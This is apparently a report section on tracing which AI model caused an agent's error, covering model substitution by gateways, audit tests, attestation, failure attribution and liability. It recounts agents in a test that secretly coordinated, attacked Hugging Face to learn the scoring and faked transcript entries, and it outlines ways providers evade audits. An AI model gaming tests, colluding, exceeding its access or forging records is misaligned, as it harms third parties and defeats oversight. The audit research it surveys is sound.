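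Even when a model correctly identifies itself, its answer is rarely precise enough for a log. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four open models and a quantised copy of each about their identity, 500 times per model. The replies gave at most the model's family and developer. When asked directly about their size or quantisation, the models answered correctly less than 5% of the time. Three of the models also identified themselves correctly much less often when given a system prompt that began "You are LLaMA".

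The name should therefore come from the software that calls the model. But that software can record only which model it requested, and another company may decide which model handles the request.

### Gateways and resellers

Many operators reach models through a gateway, a service that sells access to several developers' models through one interface. If the stock agent's software requests Birch version 5 from a gateway, it will log that name even if the gateway uses a different model. Such a switch may not be dishonest. Cai and colleagues mention that a provider might send requests to a less busy variant when the requested model is overloaded.

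Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They put 55 questions to 24 models through the developers' official services and trained a classifier to recognise each model by features of its answers, such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps. They then put the same questions to the gateways. The classifier recognised GPT-5 in 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own service. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97% and was below 50% for three.

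One gateway's figure of 48% could mean that about half the requests went to another model, or that the gateway always used one altered model that often resembled GPT-5. In a separate test of long conversations with GPT-4o, the same gateway returned four different "system fingerprints", codes that usually change when the underlying model does. OpenAI's service returned only one. An operator could easily log this code with every call. It wouldn't identify a substitute, but an investigator could start with the calls where the code suddenly changed.

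Unofficial resellers are a bigger risk. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) from three of the services. Eleven of the 24 failed a test meant to identify a model from its answers to a fixed set of queries. Two of the three endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

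To measure the test's errors, the researchers built endpoints whose models they knew. The test wrongly flagged 3% of the honest cases and missed 5% of the cases with a substituted model. With a 3% false alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11 failures. But the trial covered only three substitutions, and the test may do worse on others. The researchers treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof, and draw no conclusion about the reseller's intentions.

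An endpoint can also run the right model badly. All three services appeared to use the real Gemini 2.5 Flash, but its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's official service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. If so, a log with only the model's name would be accurate, but an investigator who tested the model through Google would not see the fault.

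### Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy

Official and well-known providers also alter models. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this that later audits often use for comparison. The auditor chooses some prompts and collects answers to them from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. The hypothesis is that both produce every possible answer with the same probability:

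```
P(y | x) = Q(y | x)

x = a prompt from the auditor's list
y = an answer
P = the trusted copy
Q = the service
```

The test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt contain the same word or piece of a word. It then computes a distance:

```
distance =   average matches between two answers from P
           + average matches between two answers from Q
           − 2 × average matches between one answer from each
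```

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the service. If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, mixed pairs, with one answer from each, should also match at about 12. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If mixed pairs match at only 9 positions, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The auditor can check whether chance could produce a distance of 6 by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

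With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77% for changes such as quantisation and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven (35%) gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. A provider can fail the test without swapping the model, for example by quantising it or implementing a setting incorrectly. But some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

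A dishonest provider can evade the test. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a quantised copy, and found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from the copy. A provider could also learn to recognise an auditor's prompts and use the real model only for those.

Log probabilities, which show the likelihood the model assigned to each word, give an auditor much more evidence of which model acted. But the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison, and the provider has to supply the log probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock service did not supply them.

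### Detecting a model that answers only some requests

Catching a provider that replaces one answer in ten is difficult because honest providers also differ in how much randomness they allow, how strongly they discourage repetition and whether they add their own system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate such differences. The test then detected none of the cases of 10% substitution in their main comparison.

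Their own test relies on the fact that an honest provider's settings shift all its answers together, while a substitute adds individual answers that look odd. It has four steps:

1. The auditor runs the claimed model on each answer the service returned, and calculates how surprising the answer was to that model. If the model assigns an answer a surprise of 60, and would expect 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the answer's score is (60 − 40) / 5 = 4.
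2. The auditor adjusts one temperature setting for the whole batch until the scores average about zero. This removes most of the effect of the provider's settings.
3. The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3.
4. The auditor flags the service if the count exceeds a threshold, which comes from running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

On 26 ordinary endpoints that Mei and colleagues treated as honest, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 US cents in fees. The table gives the detection rates for services that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of those requests:

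| Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Previous release, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Larger Qwen model that is cheaper to run | 73% | 100% |
| Smaller Qwen model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

The previous release was the hardest to detect. For the version from the developer's platform, the detection rate on longer answers stayed at or below 7% even when it supplied a quarter of them and the auditor sent 400 requests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to check a version field, because an operator moving customers from Alder version 1 to version 2 is most likely to confuse consecutive versions like these.

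A flag doesn't prove that a provider substituted another model, either. One provider openly adds its own system prompt to Qwen3.8-27B, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The auditor also needs the claimed model's weights, so only the developer of a closed model, or someone it trusted with the weights, could run the test.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, avoid the need for weights by asking models for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways, so the auditor can learn each model's habits from a trusted service. An answer that would be unusual for the claimed model counts as a "tell". If the auditor knows how often the real model and the substitute produce tells, the share of replaced answers follows:

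```
share replaced = (f − a) / (q − a)

f = tells from the service under audit    e.g. 20%
a = tells from the real model             e.g.  2%
q = tells from the substitute             e.g. 60%

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) = 0.31
```

If the auditor has never seen the substitute, q is unknown and the formula gives only a minimum share. When a substitute supplied 30% of the answers, the test detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that the random answers separated well. The test also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were supposedly serving the same model. The researchers attributed this to real differences in quantisation and low-level software. If the log is meant to identify the weights, many of those flags would be misleading.

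All of these tests judge a batch of answers, and none can establish which model produced the 900. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes outside auditors as having to check after the fact, without control over the prompts or access to the provider's internal logs, and the manufacturer would be in the same position. A December audit of the service that the stock agent used in June would show only what the service runs in December. If the agent's supplier had saved a few hundred requests and answers from June, an auditor with Birch's weights could in principle apply Mei and colleagues' test to them. The random-number test would not help, because the auditor has to send its questions while the suspect model is still answering.

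### What resemblance reveals about descent

The lineage part of a record can be wrong too, for example if Birch's maker named the wrong base model. An investigator who has both models' files can compare their weights, although this may not reveal a distillation teacher. Without the files, the investigator has to look for similarities in the models' answers that suggest a shared lineage.

Gao and colleagues measured the distances between the outputs of 13 models and found that models from the same family produced more similar outputs than models of similar size. Their test detected every swap between families, but missed about a quarter of the swaps between some pairs of Llama models.

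These error rates are for telling models apart. To test whether one model was derived from another, researchers must also measure how often the test links two unrelated models and how often it misses a true descendant. Similar outputs alone are weak evidence of descent, because two developers may have used much of the same training data.

Further training makes resemblance harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, their test could tell the fine-tuned model from the original more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the examples were computer code and the test used passages from Wikipedia. A version of Birch trained on warehouse data would therefore probably fail an equality test against its own base model, so failing the test would not show that the declared lineage was false.

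Training can also create a false resemblance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a project in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool audits that identify models by their outputs. A supplier that wanted to hide or invent a parent model might do the same. Output tests can give an investigator reason to suspect an undeclared parent, but confirming it would require the model's weights or the supplier's training records.

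### Proving which model ran

To give customers reason to trust its model field, a provider can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that protects the software and data inside from changes. The hardware hashes the software and weights loaded there and signs the hashes. If the developer of Birch has published the hash of version 5, the customer can compare it with the signed one.

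A match shows that those exact weights were loaded, but not where they came from. The provider also has to tie each answer to the protected environment, for instance with a signature, because otherwise it could attest one machine and answer from another. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown for a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor. Throughput fell by 15% when the model handled one request at a time and by 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how commercial providers work. With 64 requests, the first word of each answer took 16% longer to arrive. They concluded that the main obstacle was adoption rather than speed, because providers need suitable hardware, software that outsiders can inspect and a way to distribute the hashes.

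A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can show that an answer is the correct result of running particular weights on a particular request, without revealing either. This would establish which weights produced the 900. But generating the proof takes far more computation than generating the answer, and Cai and colleagues considered the overhead substantial for large models and lower with trusted hardware.

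A model normally chooses each word partly at random, and a number called the seed determines those random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns in the answers from verification that uses a seed shared by the provider and auditor. With the seed, the auditor can rerun the claimed model and check a specific answer. The match need not be exact, which matters because Cai and colleagues never got identical answers from a provider and their own copy of a model in 100 attempts, even with randomness switched off. This method requires the provider's cooperation as well as the model's weights, so it would be more useful to a provider that wants to prove its honesty than to a customer who doubts it.

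### Three levels of attestation

Most operators will not supply any such proof. In McGuinness's draft, which defines the optional "agent_model" claim, the value of the model's name depends on who vouches for it:

| Level | Who vouches for the model | What the name rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Platform self-attestation | The operator's own control software | The operator's internal bookkeeping |
| Hardware-rooted | An attester that includes evidence from protected hardware | The hardware, for claims about the environment in which the agent runs |
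| Independent | A separate party, such as a company that runs its agents on somebody else's platform | That party's knowledge and honesty |

An independent attester may know no more than the operator. If the manufacturer vouched for Alice's agent but learned the model's version from the operator's emails, its statement would add little to the operator's own.

The draft forbids operators to present their own word as either of the other levels. It also tells services not to treat a self-attested model name as independently verified, but it does not define a standard field for the level. McGuinness left this out because the level is the authorisation server's judgement, and a standard field would make that judgement look as authoritative as the attested facts. So "alder, version 2" looks the same in a token whether it comes from protected hardware or from a settings file that nobody has updated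 for months. When the agent acts for a user, the token identifies the attester, and a company that copies this into its log can at least find out later whom it was trusting.

The authorisation server receives only the attester's statement, so it cannot detect a model swap by itself. McGuinness acknowledges that a service with rules about model versions relies on the attester's discipline.

### How long an old version can stay in the record

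Even a careful operator's log can be out of date, because a token keeps the model name it was issued with. Suppose that tokens last for one hour and that the operator upgrades Alice's agent in the morning:

```
08:59  agent obtains a token       alder, version 1
09:00  operator upgrades the agent to version 2
09:12  order for 900 units         logged as version 1
09:59  token expires
```

For 59 minutes, the log records all of version 2's actions under version 1. An investigator comparing error rates before and after the upgrade would count the order for 900 against the wrong version.

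The error can last much longer if the agent also has a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it can exchange for new access tokens, and the server does not ask for a new statement at each exchange. If the refresh token is valid until 17:00 and the agent last uses it at 16:59, the log could still show version 1 at 17:58, almost nine hours after the upgrade.

The attester's statements can also be out of date. In the draft's example they are valid for five minutes, but McGuinness notes that some attesters issue statements that last for hours or days. The operator in Alice's case upgraded its model two days before the order, so a log that relied on a long-lived statement might still have named the old model.

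McGuinness recommends issuing a new, short-lived statement at every refresh and keeping the lifetime of access tokens short compared with the time between upgrades. The manufacturer could also log when the attester issued its statement. The entry "Alder, version 1, as of 08:59" would still be true after the upgrade, and an investigator with the operator's upgrade history would know to doubt that version 1 placed the 09:12 order.

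### An unaltered record can still be false

A hash chain would not detect any of these errors. If the purchasing system writes "version 1" at 09:12 when version 2 placed the order, it will hash and sign the entry as usual, and the entry will pass every later check for tampering. An append-only log, such as a transparency log, would also preserve the mistake. Both methods are useful against someone who edits the record after a dispute begins, but neither can correct information that was wrong when it was recorded.

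Nguyen and Husain's check for swapped models relies on a report from the computer that hosts the agent. They acknowledge that someone who controls that computer could falsify the report. The log would then contain a correctly signed entry that names the wrong model.

Their prototype also checks only the first agent that a request reaches. If the manufacturer used it as is, it would confirm that the purchasing agent ran Alder, but not that the stock agent, which supplied the 900, ran Birch.

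Nguyen and Husain suggest strengthening the log with outside witnesses, regular copies of its hashes stored elsewhere, and hardware that protects the signing key. These measures make past entries harder to alter, but of their suggestions, only hardware-backed attestation would help establish that an entry was true when it was written. Keeping the recorder separate from the agent stops a hijacked agent from writing its own log entries, but the recorder usually still gets the model's name from the operator.

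A single "model" field also hides where its contents came from. The stock agent's supplier could instead log what it requested, what the gateway reported and what anybody had checked:

```
09:11  stock agent, run 0932, answered "900"
       model requested:         Birch, version 5
       model named in response: Birch, version 5
       response came from:      the gateway
       system fingerprint:      changed since 08:40
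       hardware attestation:    none
```

If the gateway had used another model, every line of this entry would still be correct. The investigator would know that nobody had verified the model's name, that something behind the gateway had changed in the previous half-hour, and that the company running the gateway was the one to ask.

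## Whether one outcome can be divided among several models

Suppose the manufacturer has confirmed that Birch version 5 supplied the figure of 900 and that Alder version 2 placed the order. It may still want to know how much each model contributed, so that it can decide which company to approach and what to fix. The two names give it a starting point, but names would not help if hundreds of copies of one model had worked on the order together, because every log entry would contain the same name.

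### Seven hundred agents and two model names

Investigators faced this problem after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, over which California is suing OpenAI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, and many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack, apparently hoping to learn how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote this account with a researcher from Redwood Research after six days at OpenAI's offices.

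About 95% of the 700 attacking agents, or roughly 665, ran on a single research model that OpenAI had not released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A log with a model field would have listed the same model for those 665 or so agents. Recording the principal would not have distinguished any of the agents, since they all worked for OpenAI.

The shared model name was useful in one way, because OpenAI dealt with every copy at once by deactivating the research model after the incident. But the investigators had to tell the copies apart to work out what had happened.

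They managed this fairly well. They could say which agent started the main message board, which found working login credentials and which first gained deeper access to Hugging Face's servers. They also identified a coordinator that sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator.

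It is harder to say whether the attack depended on any of these agents. Another message board was already in use when the main one began, and two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart. When so many copies of one model work on similar problems, a step that one agent doesn't take may soon occur to another.

### Matching messages to agents

The agents chose their own names on the message board. METR at first doubted that each name belonged to a single agent, but later found that it usually did. Still, any agent could post under any name, and one admitted accidentally posting as another. On the last day of the period under investigation, some agents began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 published keys, but they signed only 429 of more than 60,000 messages, and one agent acted on a signed message apparently without checking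 the signature.

The investigators relied instead on transcripts, OpenAI's records of what each agent did and how it reasoned. They picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that sent each one. They found the agent and the action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one. Two of the six came from an agent whose container had reset, which erased part of its transcript and its memory. In its later reasoning, the agent mentioned messages it did not remember sending.

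This success rate depended on having nearly all the transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. With those, METR could match only three of 15 messages about the attack to the agents that wrote them, and a more detailed search by OpenAI raised this to six. The messages had included the agents' chosen names from the start, so the improvement came from having more transcripts. An operator that saves only suspicious-looking runs may later be unable to identify most of the agents involved.

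The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of them, the agent had faked at least one entry, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but could not rule out more convincing fakes. They also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The work used about $400,000 of computing credits.

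OpenAI ran all 700 agents, so dividing the attack among them would not change which company should be held responsible, whereas dividing the mistake in Alice's order could affect who pays.

### The decisive mistake

Research on finding the agent behind a failure mostly uses a benchmark called Who&When. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built it from 184 logs of failed tasks, taken from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. The aim is to name the agent responsible and the step at which it went wrong. A mistake counts as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success:

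```
Z = 1 if the task fails, 0 if it succeeds

A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if:
Z(original run) = 1   and   Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

If a log contains several decisive mistakes, the benchmark counts the earliest as the right answer. This rule is only a convention, but it affects which agent is held responsible for Alice's order. The order for 900 would have been prevented if the stock agent had answered correctly, or if the purchasing agent had questioned a quantity ten times the usual. Both mistakes are decisive, but under the benchmark's rule only the stock agent would be responsible.

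The task is difficult for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or nearly half an hour per log, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. When Zhang and colleagues gave the task to language models, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on short logs, averaging nine steps, and long logs, averaging 29. Claude Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the long logs, but the right step in only 36%.

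Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came close to these results with GPT-4o, a much older model, by having it trace how information moved between the agents:

| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Reading the whole log at once, older baseline | 60% | 16% | 48% | 5% |
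| Tracing information, GPT-4o | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The bottom three rows are not strictly comparable with the others, because Zheng and colleagues seem to have used about half of the benchmark, including only 28 long logs. The difference between 79% and 82% is therefore a single log. If each agent belonged to a different company, an investigator who trusted Opus 5's answer on a long log would still approach the wrong company more than one time in six.

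A model's internal activations may also contain information that its answer leaves out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of small open models. For one of them, Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14%. Investigators could use such a classifier to improve on a model's answers, but only if they had the model's weights.

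None of these results concern identifying models. In the automatically generated systems, which make up most of the benchmark, every agent ran on GPT-4o. The methods can point to the stock agent, but the investigator can look up which model it was using only if somebody recorded that.

### Following the wrong number backwards

The method that Liao and colleagues developed has five stages. Applied to Alice's order, they would go roughly as follows:

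1. Find the step where the failure became visible, which is the order for 900 units.
2. Work out which steps supplied information to which others. The order used a quantity from the purchasing agent, which got it from the stock agent, which had read the warehouse database.
3. Follow the relevant chain back from the order, then read it forwards and mark where an error enters, where an agent passes it on and where an agent corrects it. Also look for loops in which agents keep repeating an action that fails.
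4. Choose up to four steps that might be the decisive mistake.
5. Ask a language model whether correcting each step would have prevented the failure.

The third stage separates the agent that introduced the error from the agents that repeated it. When the researchers left out the candidates found by tracing errors and used only those found from loops, step-level accuracy on long logs fell from 33% to under 2%.

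Tracing works only if the log contains what the agents told each other, and a nested delegation chain doesn't include that. The fifth stage is also only a model's opinion about what would have happened, since nobody reruns the task.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) reran the task. They simulated the back office of an online shop, where an agent issues refunds, cancels orders and corrects stock levels, and collected 62 runs that failed consistently. A second model reads one of these runs, picks a step and proposes a different action. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. The program does this five times.

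The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, so the program also restarts it five times with its original action. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

```
success with the new action         4 of 5  =  80%
success with the original action    1 of 5  =  20%
score                                          60 points
```

Grok 4.7 had the highest average score of the 13 models, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too small to support a ranking. Of the 62 failures, there were five that no model could repair. Each run involved only one agent, so the experiment did not test how to divide a failure among several. One could apply the same procedure to the stock agent's answer and then to the purchasing agent's decision to accept it.

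A replay is stronger evidence than a reading of the log because it tests a claim about cause. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that researchers who attribute a failure to an agent's history should report such a replay, with a numerical measure of how well it worked. It also proposes that they compare the live run with a restored run in which they changed nothing. Without this comparison, a difference caused by restoring the run could look like an effect of the corrected step.

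But a failure may not have begun at the step that could have repaired it. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that any effective intervention scores well on their measure, even if it doesn't address the earliest cause. If the manufacturer had a checkout agent that could have refused the order, changing that agent's action would score well, even though the agent had nothing to do with the extra zero.

Replay also works only if somebody can restore the original situation. The manufacturer could copy its purchasing system as it was at 09:11, but it would need the supplier of the stock agent to restore that agent and its data. Because re-runs vary, the manufacturer would also need many more than five to measure a fault that appears only occasionally.

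### Clues that give the answer away

Some of the high scores in this research come from flaws in the tests. To produce failures with a known cause, researchers often insert an error into a run that would otherwise have succeeded, and this can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a newer benchmark of this type, Who&When Pro. They trained a simple classifier that used only the words of one step at a time. In the two agent systems that recorded their reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. GPT-4.1, which was given the whole run, found it in 59% of the runs from one of those systems.

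In that system, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped immediately after the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". Given this audit, high scores on those runs are weak evidence that anyone can diagnose real failures.

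On another benchmark, a classifier that saw only the current turn found 66% of the inserted errors but 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the natural ones. The manufacturer is dealing with a natural failure, so it should give little weight to scores measured on inserted errors.

The test closest to Alice's case requires a model to name every faulty agent in a conversation, rather than just one. GPT-4.1 named exactly the right set in 21% of cases. On a measure that gives partial credit, it scored 50.0%, while blaming every agent scored 49.2%. GPT-4.1 is now old, and current models may do considerably better. But a company whose agent had done nothing wrong would have good reason to reject a method that scores about the same as blaming everyone.

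### Dividing a 60% chance between two models

Even a perfect list of the faulty agents would not show how much each one contributed to the outcome. Canale and Soulis mention a method, Causal Agent Replay, that divides credit among interacting steps using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The method has so far been validated on synthetic models. The rule is simple enough to apply to Alice's order.

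Suppose that the manufacturer could repeat the request many times with different models. It replaces Birch with a forecaster that never adds a zero, or Alder with a buyer that always queries an unusual quantity unless the forecast looks convincing. It then measures how often a wrong order results:

| | Reliable forecaster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful buyer** | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| **Alder** | 0.10 | 0.60 |

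Alder alone raises the chance of a wrong order to 0.10, Birch alone raises it to 0.20, and the two together raise it to 0.60. An obvious way to measure each model's contribution is to see how much the manufacturer would gain by removing it:

```
without Alder:   0.60 − 0.20  =  0.40 saved
without Birch:   0.60 − 0.10  =  0.50 saved
total                            0.90
```

The total is more than the 0.60 that could be saved. Of that 0.60, 0.10 comes from Alder alone and 0.20 from Birch alone. The remaining 0.30 arises only when Alder fails to question Birch's mistakes. Removing either model eliminates this 0.30, so the calculation counts it twice.

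Shapley's rule avoids the double counting by adding the models one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds:

```
                        Alder adds    Birch adds
Alder first, then Birch    0.10          0.50
Birch first, then Alder    0.40          0.20
average                    0.25          0.35      total 0.60
```

In effect, each model keeps the part it causes alone and takes half of the part they cause together.

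Copies of one model can create the opposite problem. If either of two agents would have broken into a server without the other's help, removing just one of them prevents no harm. The shares calculated this way add up to zero, even though the break-in happened. Shapley's rule would assign half to each agent. Many of the 700 agents in the July attack may have been replaceable in this way, but OpenAI would have learned less from a list of 700 tiny shares than from a record of what each agent did.

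### What the shares assume

The shares depend on what replaces each model. In the table above, Birch's replacement was a perfect forecaster. If the manufacturer's real alternative was an ordinary forecaster that also adds a zero sometimes, the results might be:

| | Ordinary forecaster | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful buyer** | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **Alder** | 0.40 | 0.60 |

There is now a 0.10 chance of a wrong order with neither Alder nor Birch, so only 0.50 is left to divide. Alder's share rises from 0.25 to 0.35, and Birch's falls from 0.35 to 0.15. The larger share has moved from Birch to Alder, although neither model has changed. Each developer would have a reason to argue for the comparison that gave its own model the smaller share.

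The number of combinations to measure also grows quickly, from four with two models to 1,024 with ten. With 100 runs of each combination, a true rate of 0.60 could easily be measured as anything from 0.50 to 0.70, and such errors carry over into the shares.

### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

Suppose the 810 unwanted units cost $4 each, a loss of $3,240. Dividing the loss in proportion to the first set of shares would charge $1,350 to Alder's developer and $1,890 to Birch's. This calculation doesn't show that either developer should pay, because the shares describe how often such orders go wrong, and a model can raise that rate even if nobody was careless.

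Blame depends on facts that are not in the table. If Birch's developer had warned its customers to check every quantity above a certain size, and the operator had ignored the warning, most people would blame the operator. The shares would stay the same in that case, and also if the developer had known about the fault and hidden it.

Splitting the 0.30 equally between Alder and Birch is another convention, and it takes no account of their jobs. Someone might reasonably argue that checking the quantity was the purchasing agent's task, so Alder should bear all of the 0.30. Someone else might assign it to the operator, which connected the two agents and never tested them together. The calculation gives the operator no share because it includes only models.

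The figures are still useful to an engineer. They would show the operator that, even if it kept Birch, a better check on unusual quantities could prevent up to 0.40 of the 0.60.

### Making one company pay the whole loss

Courts can award compensation without calculating each party's exact share of responsibility. Under joint and several liability, a rule found in many legal systems, a person who has suffered one indivisible loss can recover all of it from any party legally responsible. The party that pays can then seek a contribution from the others.

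If a court found that the operator and the stock agent's supplier had both been careless, the manufacturer could collect the full $3,240 from the operator. The operator would then have to pursue the supplier for its share, and would bear the shortfall if the supplier had gone bankrupt. Under several liability, each company would instead owe only its own share, and the manufacturer would lose whatever the supplier could not pay.

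Many American states have restricted the joint rule. In California injury cases, for example, it covers economic losses such as medical bills, but each defendant owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. When a court has to set percentages, it compares the parties' fault and need not measure how often the accident would have happened without each of them.

Sometimes nobody can tell which party caused the loss. In *Summers v. Tice*, decided by the California Supreme Court in 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit his eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the other had fired the shot.

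A court might apply similar reasoning if the extra zero could have come from either the stock agent or the operator's own software. The analogy is imperfect because both hunters were plainly careless, whereas a company whose agent made a mistake may have taken every reasonable precaution. The manufacturer's contract with the operator might also settle the matter first. But if the burden of proof does shift, a company may have to pay if it lacks the records to clear itself.

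### Who keeps the joint record

The companies that most need a joint record are therefore often those that expect to pay first. The manufacturer may need only enough evidence to hold the operator liable, but to recover anything from the supplier, the operator must show the request its agent sent and the reply it got from the stock agent.

No company in Alice's case sees the whole job. Each can record its own part at first hand:

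| Company | What it can record |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The order as it arrived, the limits on the agent and anything Alice approved |
| Operator | The request to the stock agent, the answer, and the version of Alder it used |
| Stock agent's supplier | The request it received, the data the agent read, the answer and the model it requested |
| Gateway or model developer | The model that handled the request |

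Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the parties write their own records, linked by the shared trace identifier, rather than rely on a central observer. They also suggest that each agent could send its records directly to the other agent's record store. The operator would then have had the supplier's record of the "900" since that morning, and the supplier could not have quietly changed it after a dispute began. But each company would still be writing the records about its own agent, with no independent service involved.

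The design does not require anyone to take part. Whether anyone can impose that requirement depends on who controls the agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs every agent, it can require them all to keep compatible logs. If several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, such as a marketplace, those rules can make logging a condition of entry. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and the records an organisation needs may belong to a company it has never dealt with.

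Alice's order falls between the last two. The manufacturer and the stock agent's supplier each have a contract with the operator, but they may have none with each other. Only the operator can link the two sides, so it is the natural company to coordinate the record. The manufacturer could require the operator to pass the same terms on to its suppliers: keeping the trace identifier, saving the requests and answers for the same agreed period, and handing them over in a dispute.
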